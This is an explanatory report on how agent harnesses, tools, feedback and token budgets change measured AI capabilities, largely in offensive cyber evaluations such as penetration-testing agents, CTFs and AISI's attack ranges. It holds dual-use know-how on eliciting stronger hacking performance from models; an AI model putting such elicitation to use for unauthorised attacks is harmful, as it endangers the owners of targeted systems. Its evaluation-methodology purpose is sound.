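Results from Ji and colleagues suggest that the environment helps a model find a flaw at least as much as it helps exploit one. They conclude, however, that it mainly helps a model exploit a flaw it has already found. On InterCode-CTF, their agent identified the flaw in 69 puzzles with the basic command line and in 82 with the improved one, a gain of 13, while the number of puzzles it solved rose by 12. The agent may have found more flaws because the better decompiler made programs easier to understand.

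### Feedback with newer models

Naptime and the improved CTF environments changed several things at once. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of feedback, and used models from 2026. It had 60 targets in 16 real programs. Each target was a branch, a point where the program can take one of two routes, and the model had to write an input that sent the program down a specified route. This is one of the skills needed to find flaws, but the test did not require models to find or exploit any.

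In both conditions, the model worked as an agent with access to the source code for up to 24 hours. In one condition, it could also use a checker that reported roughly how close its latest input had come to the target. Across seven models run in the same harness, Claude Code, the average success rate was 19.3% without the checker and 36.4% with it.

With feedback, the share of runs that reached the function containing the target rose from 62.6% to 75.2%, and the share of those runs that then hit the target rose from 30.8% to 48.4%. Without the checker, some runs ended after a near miss because the agent couldn't tell that its input had failed.

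Gains varied widely between models. GLM-5.1 went from 1.7% to 23.3%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 both went from 8.3% to 35.0%. Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest of the seven, went only from 50.0% to 55.0%. That gain is three targets out of 60 and could be chance, since each model had one attempt per target. The strongest model gained least in SWE-Test, whereas the weakest gained least in Naptime. Feedback may help most when a model can act on it but can't yet succeed without it, which would fit both results. However, the tasks were too different for the comparison to be more than suggestive.

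More reasoning partly made up for the missing feedback. Without the checker, raising GLM-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate from 6.7% to 18.3%. That was still below the 25.0% it achieved at low effort with the checker.

The harness also affected how much the checker helped. In Terminus 2, another general-purpose harness, Kimi-K2.6 scored 3.6% without feedback and 3.7% with it, even though the model consulted the checker about 25 times in its median run. Something about the harness prevented the model from using that feedback to produce a better input.

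### What testers now provide

The models in the Naptime experiments were all released in 2024 or earlier, and testers have since come to use such tools routinely. UK AISI's *Standard Tools* lists the tools built into its testing software, Inspect, including a command line, Python, a shell that keeps its state between commands, a text editor and web search. A model can also operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. UK AISI says Inspect can run outside agents such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, so testers can use the same software as many customers.

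Testers still have to guess which tools a model will need, which UK AISI says is hard to predict for long tasks. It found that some existing test environments could run Python securely but didn't give the agent access to files or the internet, so it built its own to allow more. Specialised tools are harder to anticipate than general ones. A user with a better decompiler, or a checker written for one task, could get results that the testers did not.

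Glazunov and Brand warned that the challenges used to test Naptime were far simpler than real security research, where much of the work is deciding where to look. Naptime later developed into Big Sleep, a collaboration with Google DeepMind, whose agent found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google Project Zero (2024) reported the flaw to SQLite's developers in early October 2024, and they fixed it the same day.

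Newer models seem to depend less on specialised software for this work. Shi and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that its current models can find serious unknown flaws in well-tested programs without a specialised harness. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged a 100% success rate on isolated challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Better tools cannot raise Astra's score on those challenges, but they might still help against fully hardened targets, where Irregular did not see the model succeed. OpenAI claims that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems "with the right tools and access".

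## Purpose-built agent harnesses

Some companies and research groups have gone beyond adding tools and built whole harnesses for one kind of work. Much of the published evidence is about penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

### The parts of a specialised harness

A specialised harness usually adds several of these parts to the plain loop of actions and results:

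- a coordinator, which decides what to work on next and hands out tasks;
- specialist sub-agents, each with its own instructions for one type of task;
- a memory outside the model's input, where agents can look up what they have already found;
- tools made for models, which accept simple text commands and return short, readable results;
- validators, which test each claimed success before the harness accepts it.

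XBOW, which sells an automated testing platform, uses all five. It built its own tools because language models have trouble operating the browsers and security programs that human testers use. Research systems combine the parts differently. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) describes two. MAPTA has a coordinator, an agent that carries out the work and an agent that validates it. PentestGPT V2 gives the model 38 tools and a memory, estimates how hard each line of attack will be, and searches through the alternatives.

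Harnesses include validators because models often report flaws that don't exist. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found that about 30% of recent models' reports of flaws in its products were false, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The rate fell as the company adapted the models to its code.

Dividing the work among agents also loses some information as they pass it to one another. *Hackers or Hallucinators* (2026), a comparison of penetration-testing systems, found that several harnesses with a single ReAct agent did well on CTF-style tasks, and attributes this to one agent seeing the whole history of the attempt. On harder tasks, their performance depended more on how they managed memory.

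### GPT-5 and XBOW

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and judged that it would give "limited assistance" to a moderately skilled attacker. According to the system card, the model did about as well as its predecessor o3 on CTFs and, like o3, couldn't solve any of the cyber ranges unaided. OpenAI called these results likely lower bounds.

Eight days later, De Moor and Ziegler (2025), two members of XBOW's staff, published a much higher estimate in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*. They reported that XBOW's agent scored 79% on an internal benchmark with GPT-5, up from 55% with a combination of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. XBOW also repeated a run on live systems listed on HackerOne, where companies invite hackers to test their systems. With GPT-5, the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time. The median number of steps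 to build a working exploit fell from 24 to 17.

XBOW kept the harness fixed and changed the model, so the 24-point rise is a difference between models. De Moor and Ziegler concluded that their platform had unlocked a dormant capability in GPT-5, but their experiment didn't measure what the harness added. To measure that, XBOW would have had to run GPT-5 in a plain harness on the same tasks.

The table combines XBOW's two scores with two invented sets of scores for a plain harness.

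| Setup | Previous models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| XBOW's harness (measured) | 55% | 79% |
| Plain harness, case A (invented) | 46% | 70% |
| Plain harness, case B (invented) | 45% | 45% |

Both cases fit everything XBOW reported. In case A, the harness adds nine points to either model. In case B, it adds ten points to the previous models and 34 to GPT-5. Statisticians call the pattern in case B an interaction, meaning that the gain from the harness depends on the model. If *H* is the specialised harness and *P* a plain one, then

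*interaction* = [*f*(new, *H*) − *f*(old, *H*)] − [*f*(new, *P*) − *f*(old, *P*)]

The interaction is zero in case A and 24 points in case B. XBOW measured only the first bracket.

OpenAI's tests suggest that the second bracket was close to zero. If so, XBOW's harness revealed a difference between models that OpenAI's tests largely missed, although OpenAI reports that GPT-5 solved a simulated-network challenge that o3 did not. However, OpenAI used different tasks and compared GPT-5 with o3, which had also done poorly in XBOW's platform.

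De Moor and Ziegler offered a plausible reason why the effect of XBOW's platform depended on the model. Early reasoning models had done worse in the platform than ordinary ones because they tried to deduce where a flaw must be instead of looking for it. One agent running DeepSeek R1 thought for many minutes before sending the website its first request. GPT-5 explored first, and it could write long, correct sequences of commands that combined exploring with the next step of an attack. This explanation rests on XBOW's interpretation of its own runs, and the company had a commercial interest in the result.

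XBOW's later figures are also for different models in a fixed harness. In *GPT-5.5*, Ziegler (2026) reports that XBOW's platform missed 40% of known vulnerabilities with GPT-5, 18% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 10% with GPT-5.5.

### Incalmo and the contribution of hand-written software

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) compared harnesses while keeping the model fixed. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 computers, with known flaws and no defenders. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 had five attempts at each network, of up to 75 minutes each. The researchers counted a network as breached if the model reached at least one critical computer or file in any attempt.

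In a plain loop with a command line, Sonnet 4 breached 3 of the 40 networks (7.5%), even though a security expert at an AI developer had helped write the prompt. With the same weights, it breached 37 (92.5%) in Incalmo.

In Incalmo, the model only plans, choosing among five broad tasks such as scanning a network or moving to another computer. Conventional programs written by the researchers carry out these tasks using libraries of known exploits. Other software records what the agent has found and suggests possible routes through the network.

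Singer and colleagues removed parts of the harness on ten of the networks to see which parts mattered. When they replaced the five broad tasks with 19 low-level actions, none of ten models breached any network. When they kept the tasks but stopped the models from consulting the records and suggested routes, each model breached one to five fewer networks. They also replaced the hand-written programs with Sonnet 3.5 on three networks. It failed on all three when it replaced every program, but could still succeed when it replaced only one, depending on which program it was.

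Much of the gain therefore came from expertise the researchers had written into software. The gain still counts as headroom, because the weights stayed the same and anyone can download Incalmo. But it is weaker evidence of skills already present in Sonnet 4 than a gain from a better prompt would be. Conventional software alone didn't seem to be enough either. Caldera, an established attack tool with more than 1,000 built-in actions and no language model, failed on the ten networks where the team tried it.

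The harness mattered more than the choice of model. With Incalmo, each of the ten models breached six to nine of the ten networks. On a network modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, Sonnet 4 in the plain loop stole one file, while the smaller Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo took data from 25 databases. A tester who tried only the plain loop could have wrongly concluded that none of these models was capable of such attacks.

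The same team built the harness and the networks, so Incalmo's library may suit those networks better than others. It also handles only known flaws. However, a smaller experiment with different software had a similar result. In *Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2026), no model solved either of two robotics challenges in a general-purpose harness, but the open-weight models Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved both in a workflow that combined a model's planning with fixed rules.

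### Memory and the ARC-AGI-3 scores

A harness can also have a large effect even if it contains no expertise about the task. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the player has to discover the rules and goals. The games aren't hazardous, but they show how much performance on a long task can depend on what the harness lets a model remember.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every developer's models the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the developer designed for its own model. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a long run with a summary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these scores on games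 that are not fully public:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% for the Standard harness and 99.9% for the Provider Adapter are each harness's best result, and they come from different effort settings. Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter added 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 points at low effort. Reasoning effort had a large effect in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter, where scores were close to 100% at every setting.

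The Provider Adapter run cost less than the Standard one at every effort level, so higher spending doesn't explain the gain. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

OpenAI had already investigated the cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reported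 only the combined effect of the two changes.

Developers train these models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so the Provider Adapter mostly restores conditions that the Standard harness removes. Turtayev and colleagues made similar repairs to the InterCode-CTF loop, which lost earlier context. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, and its testers could easily use them too. An outside tester who runs every developer's models in one generic harness is more likely to leave such settings out and underestimate a model.

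Comparing scores from different harnesses also exaggerates progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* similarly compares Claude Opus 5's 99.95% in the Strands harness with its official score of 30.16%. The difference measures the harness's effect only if both scores come from the same games.

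### Plain coding agents as a baseline

Incalmo's advantage was so large partly because Sonnet 4 did very badly without it. A plain coding agent with a newer model is a harder baseline to beat. Dhakal and colleagues at Kroda Labs tested Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, with no security-specific additions. They ran it twice on each of 104 website-hacking challenges published by XBOW and compared its scores with those that the builders of MAPTA and PentestGPT V2 had published for the same or nearly the same models.

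| Model | Plain Codex, average of one attempt | Plain Codex, solved in either of two attempts | Specialised harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 77.9% | 76.9% (MAPTA) |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 88.5% | 85.0% (PentestGPT V2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | no matching score |

With one attempt each, the specialised harnesses led plain Codex by 9.6 and 5.2 percentage points. Two attempts with plain Codex scored higher than one attempt with either harness, so a user could get roughly the same gain from a better harness or from more computation. MAPTA was cheaper, though, at about $0.21 per challenge compared with about $0.53 for two Codex attempts with GPT-5.

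These results also weaken the idea that GPT-5 showed its hacking skill only on XBOW's platform. GPT-5 solved 67.3% of these challenges in a harness made for ordinary programming. That figure can't fill the gap in XBOW's own comparison, though, because XBOW got its 79% on a benchmark it described as internal.

The measured advantage of a specialised harness depends on which plain agent it is compared with. Dhakal and colleagues also ran GPT-5 in two other coding agents, OpenCode and Pi, which averaged 53.4% and 50.0%. MAPTA's lead over Pi was 27 points, compared with ten over Codex. Codex cost more than twice as much to run as either OpenCode or Pi, partly because it explored for longer. Adding security advice to the prompt did not give the same benefit as a specialised harness. GPT-5 solved 70 challenges in each default run, but between 58 and 68 with either of two security-specific prompts.

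The comparison with MAPTA and PentestGPT V2 is only approximate. Dhakal and colleagues used published scores instead of rerunning the two systems, the budgets differed, and about 40 challenges needed repairs before they would run. Chance also affects the scores. In the two default GPT-5 runs, 22 of the 104 challenges were solved in one run but not the other. Both runs happened to solve the same number, but Pi's two totals differed by 12 challenges, more than either specialised harness's lead.

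Changing the model had a larger effect than changing the harness. Plain Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 92.3%, slightly more than PentestGPT V2's 91% with Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.5 had a higher spending limit than GPT-5, but it solved 89 of the 104 challenges within GPT-5's $0.75 limit. A specialised harness could add at most eight points to GPT-5.5's score on this set, though the gain might be larger on a harder set.

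*Cochise* (2026) describes how builders of penetration-testing agents gradually replaced complex early harnesses with simpler ones that use stronger models. The paper raises the question of whether specialised harnesses only make up for weaknesses that later models won't have, but says they will probably remain useful for small models.

Coordination can still help strong models when there is a lot to search. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* reports an experiment in which Anthropic used Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 to look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities using 6.5 million tokens, while agents that shared information found 266 using 27 million. The coordinated agents found about three times as many per token, but the separate agents might have found more with the same number of tokens.

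### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

Developers adapt their coding agents to their own models, which might give those agents an advantage over a tester's general harness. METR tested this outside hacking, on the software tasks it uses to estimate a model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

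METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code with the same model in a simple ReAct loop. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, METR's more elaborate harness. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several others propose actions and others rate the proposals. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

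Part of the reason may be that Claude Code and Codex are mainly for people who check on the agent as it works. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, though no user was there to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a plan after discovering that it had led to a poor solution. Opus 4.5's result in Claude Code barely changed when METR raised the token budget from 8 million to 32 million, so a shortage of tokens probably wasn't the cause.

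The test is stronger evidence against a very large advantage for these agents than against a moderate one. METR's time-horizon estimates are uncertain, and its original figure for GPT-5 was 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. METR also thought that small changes, such as a prompt that discouraged giving up early, could moderately improve results in both coding agents. It tested Codex with GPT-5 but not with GPT-5-Codex, a version specialised for that harness, and doubted that switching models would more than double the time horizon.

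In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. If these results hold up, a tester who used either harness for both models would underestimate one of the models, and a more elaborate harness would not be the safer choice.

### Small models and the flaws that Mythos found

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a limited-access model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. AISLE, a company whose own system finds and fixes such flaws, then tested how much of this work far cheaper models could do. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, argued that the system around the model matters more than the model.

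One of Anthropic's main examples was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Fort gave the faulty function to eight models, along with some background on where its input came from. Each model had one reply and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its weights for each token.

Results on a subtler flaw, in OpenBSD, varied much more between models. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120b reconstructed the core of the problem, while Qwen3 32B labeled the code sound. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that results also varied between large models when another group, Vidoc, tried to reproduce the findings. Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none.

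The main objection is that Fort did much of the search himself by choosing which code to show the models. One commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. Fort called the results an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. He replied that a good harness narrows the search in the same way before it calls the model, but his experiment didn't include that step.

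A model that flags every function as vulnerable would also have found the FreeBSD flaw. After a reader raised this problem, Fort gave six of the models the repaired function three times each. They wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all three of its runs.

False alarms become a serious problem in a large search. If one function in 1,000 has a serious flaw, a model that flags every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones would raise 666 false alarms for each real flaw. The false-alarm rate is probably lower on ordinary code than on the repaired function, which closely resembles the flawed one. Even so, a harness built around such a model would need a validator to reject most of its reports and a way to choose which code to examine.

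In a discussion of the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort distinguished these small experiments from AISLE's full system. He said AISLE had found six confirmed flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, after Mythos had found one. His later comparison, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, counts three publicly recorded FreeBSD flaws for each company in the same release cycle. These figures compare complete systems that differ in both model and harness, and the human effort behind them may differ too. To separate the effects of model and harness, someone would have to run Mythos and a small model in both AISLE's system and a plain harness, on the same code and with the same budget.

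## Larger token budgets

Raising the token budget is the simplest change a user can make to an agent. It needs no new prompt, tool or software, except a way to continue a long attempt after the model's context window is full.

### How a long attempt uses its tokens

An agent uses up its token budget much faster than the length of its output suggests, because the harness resends the whole record of the attempt to the model at every turn, and all of it counts towards the total. If the record grows by 2,000 tokens per turn, the model reads 20,000 tokens at turn 10 and 200,000 at turn 100. Over the 100 turns it reads about 10 million tokens, although the final record contains only 200,000.

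Rereading is relatively cheap because AI companies usually charge less for input that their servers have recently processed and stored, so a high token count doesn't necessarily mean a high cost. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which counts new input, stored input and output together, finds that token use and dollar cost relate differently to accuracy.

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can read at once. If the window holds 200,000 tokens, the agent in the example fills it at turn 100 and cannot use a budget larger than 10 million tokens. Compaction lets the agent continue past this point by replacing the earlier turns with a summary that the model writes. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among their models. If each summary cuts the record to 10,000 tokens, the agent in the example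 gets another 60 turns before the next compaction. A budget of 50 million tokens is then enough for about 700 turns. However, a summary can leave out a detail that matters later.

The agent can use the extra turns to carry out more steps, check its work, or try another approach after one fails, but it may also use them for work that adds little. *Transect* (2026) broke down the tokens from one long run in which an agent wrote a research paper. Of 14.5 million tokens of new work, 7.8 million went to reviewing the paper, 2.9 million to writing it up, and only about 22,000, or less than 0.2%, to thinking of solutions. A single run can't establish a pattern, but it shows that an agent may not use a larger budget where it is most needed.

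### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the two for 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own CTFs. For each task, it used the successful run that needed the fewest tokens, whichever model produced it. The results fit a power law:

*tokens needed* ≈ *c* × (*human time*)ᵃ

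*c* is a constant and the exponent *a* is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if the exponent is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if it is 0.7. Because AISI used only the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, wasteful runs are unlikely to be the main explanation.

AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These are only a rough guide, because they rise faster than the fitted exponent allows. Even with an exponent of 1, a 40-hour working week needs only 40 times as many tokens as an hour, or 120 million if an hour takes three million.

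If a tester gives every task the same token cap, agents have enough tokens for the short tasks but run out on the long ones. The score then understates the length of task the model can handle. This is a particular problem for hazard tests, because a realistic attack takes much longer than a typical puzzle. However, the time a task takes a human is only loosely related to the number of tokens an agent needs, and AISI has tested this relationship only for hacking and software.

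### The cumulative success curve

To see how a score depends on the budget, testers can run every attempt with a high cap and record when each one succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues define a curve for this. For attempt *i*, let *s*ᵢ be its final score, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens used when it first reached that score. The attempt's score at a budget of *t* tokens is

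*S*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ if κᵢ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise

and the cumulative success curve is the average over all *N* attempts:

*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *S*ᵢ(*t*)

Suppose a tester makes four attempts at a task, each with a cap of 50 million tokens. One succeeds after 1 million tokens, one after 8 million and one after 30 million, and the last fails. The success rate is 25% at 1 million tokens, 50% at 8 million and 75% at 30 million. The same four runs give an estimate for every smaller cap, provided the agent would have behaved the same way under it.

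The slope at the cap shows whether the score was still rising when the test stopped:

*g* = [*S*(cap) − *S*(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

The slope is the gain from the last doubling of the token budget divided by log₁₀ 2, about 0.30, which converts the gain to percentage points per tenfold increase. If the score was 60% at 25 million tokens and 63% at 50 million, the slope is 3/0.30, or about 10 points. McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak when the slope is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

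All ten models analysed on AISI's CTFs were still above this level at 50 million tokens. Even at that budget, their scores were lower bounds.

### The AISI and Irregular tests

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published the first of these hacking results in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, 20 times as many as Pattern Labs had given GPT-5 in pre-release tests, and used a method similar to compaction.

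Earlier models often stopped improving soon after the usual limits, because they lost track of their progress or couldn't recover from mistakes. Newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those as tasks the models couldn't do.

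A single attempt cost little. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to $20 on most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few. Testing costs more than a single attack because testers need many tasks and several attempts at each. At $10 per run, five attempts at each of 71 CTFs cost $3,550 for one model, which is still a small expense for a large AI developer.

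AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold. The budget grows 25-fold, or log₂ 25 ≈ 4.64 doublings, so the 25-point gain works out to about 5.4 points per doubling.

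| Token budget | Success rate on this line |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% |
| 4 million | 10% |
| 8 million | 16% |
| 16 million | 21% |
| 32 million | 27% |
| 50 million | 30% |
| 100 million | 35% |

The first doubling adds 2 million tokens per attempt and the last adds 50 million, but both produce the same gain. The line can't hold at every budget, because it would give a success rate slightly below zero at 1 million tokens.

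The trend may not hold at very large budgets either. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It measured solution quality in Elo points, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Independent attempts gain 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Several agents gained more at small budgets by building on their own earlier work. At larger budgets they still improved, but gained less from each tenfold increase. Extending a straight line past the largest tested budget could therefore overestimate what more tokens would add.

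AISI had enough runs to show that larger budgets help, but too few to estimate the success rates precisely. It also couldn't determine exactly how much of the gain came from the harness and how much from the model. But models with the same type of harness differed in how well they used a large budget, so at least some of the gain depends on the model.

### Time horizons at small and large budgets

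AISI normally measures progress in hacking with a much smaller budget. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which it published in May 2026, gives each model 2.5 million tokens per task and estimates its time horizon at an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. In February, AISI had estimated that the leading models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

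UK AISI acknowledges that the small token budget understates what models can do. It keeps the cap so that old and new models remain comparable, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. In July, AISI still used 2.5 million tokens per attempt to compare open-weight models with closed ones.

In the July analysis, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, according to AISI. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. A 20-fold increase in budget lengthened the horizon six- or sevenfold. If tokens were the only obstacle, the power law would predict an increase of at least 20-fold, so models must also fail long tasks for other reasons.

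The token budget also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. Among models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. Both are shorter than 4.7 months, partly because they cover only recent models, including GPT-5.5, which had beaten the older trend.

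The direction of these results is more certain than their size. In May, AISI's suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, a 14-hour horizon extrapolates beyond anything it tested. The 2-hour figure is also hard to interpret, because AISI reports that GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens. A model can do this and still have a short estimated horizon if it fails some of the shorter tasks, since human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI.

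GPT-5.5 solved the sixth task on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time within 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget could raise its score only on harder tests.

### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. None of the models AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With the standard cap of 2.5 million, testers would have seen only partial progress.

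The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports the first complete attacks, from April 2026. With up to 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Performance was still improving at the token limit. Weaker models gained much less from the extra tokens. According to The Decoder, AISI's chart shows older models such as GPT-4o levelling off early, while Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 climb steeply past 1 million tokens.

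A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and AISI reports that GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The difference between 3 and 6 isn't headroom, because the newer version has different weights. It could also be due to chance, since each model had only ten attempts.

In December 2026, AISI published results for Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger defences and no deliberately planted attack route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

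GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The 50-million-token cap from March would therefore have cut off at least half of its successful runs. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI thought larger budgets or better harnesses could improve the results further. However, a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

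Some tasks need even more tokens. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models couldn't on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

### Gains outside hacking

Larger budgets help much less on some other kinds of task. McFadyen and colleagues tested three generations of Anthropic's Opus models and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series on five benchmarks outside hacking. They used the same ReAct harness for every model, with compaction and much larger budgets than usual. Each model made ten attempts at every task, five of them with feedback on whether its answers were correct. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the software stopped it if it kept repeating itself.

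The table shows the average gain from the usual budget to the largest one tested. Where published tests use a range of budgets, the top of that range counts as the usual budget. The last column shows the average gain per doubling of the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
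| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench scores rose little in total because the benchmark's usual budget was already close to the largest one tested. But they rose almost as much per doubling of the budget as FrontierMath scores did, and all six models were still improving at the cap. SWE-Bench Pro scores had nearly levelled off by 16 million tokens. HealthBench scores hardly changed even though the budget grew 625-fold.

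AISI's July analysis reports a much larger gain for software tasks, about 25% across TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. That figure measures the increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens, so it includes gains that testers with budgets above 1 million already see. How much extra tokens can add to a pre-release estimate depends as much on the budget the testers used as on the kind of task.

The averages for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam don't show the large differences between models. The FrontierMath result is especially uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

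Scores on HealthBench may have improved so little because its questions test knowledge that more thinking can't supply. McFadyen and colleagues also suggest that the harness may have been poorly suited to the benchmark, or that the AI model grading the answers may have been unable to tell good answers from better ones.

Extra tokens can fail to help even when an agent has tools and can test its work. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents assigned to improve another AI model by training it. Extra tokens raised the trained model's scores on easier tests of school mathematics and programming, mostly early on. On the hardest test, a mathematics competition, the trained model solved one more problem when the agents used about 14 million more tokens, a difference that could have been chance. The agents used the extra tokens to refine their initial strategy, but they needed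 a different one.

### Feedback during the attempt

A larger budget is more useful if the agent can tell when it has failed. McFadyen and colleagues measured this by comparing attempts with and without feedback on whether the model's answer was correct. Without feedback, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. With feedback, the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer.

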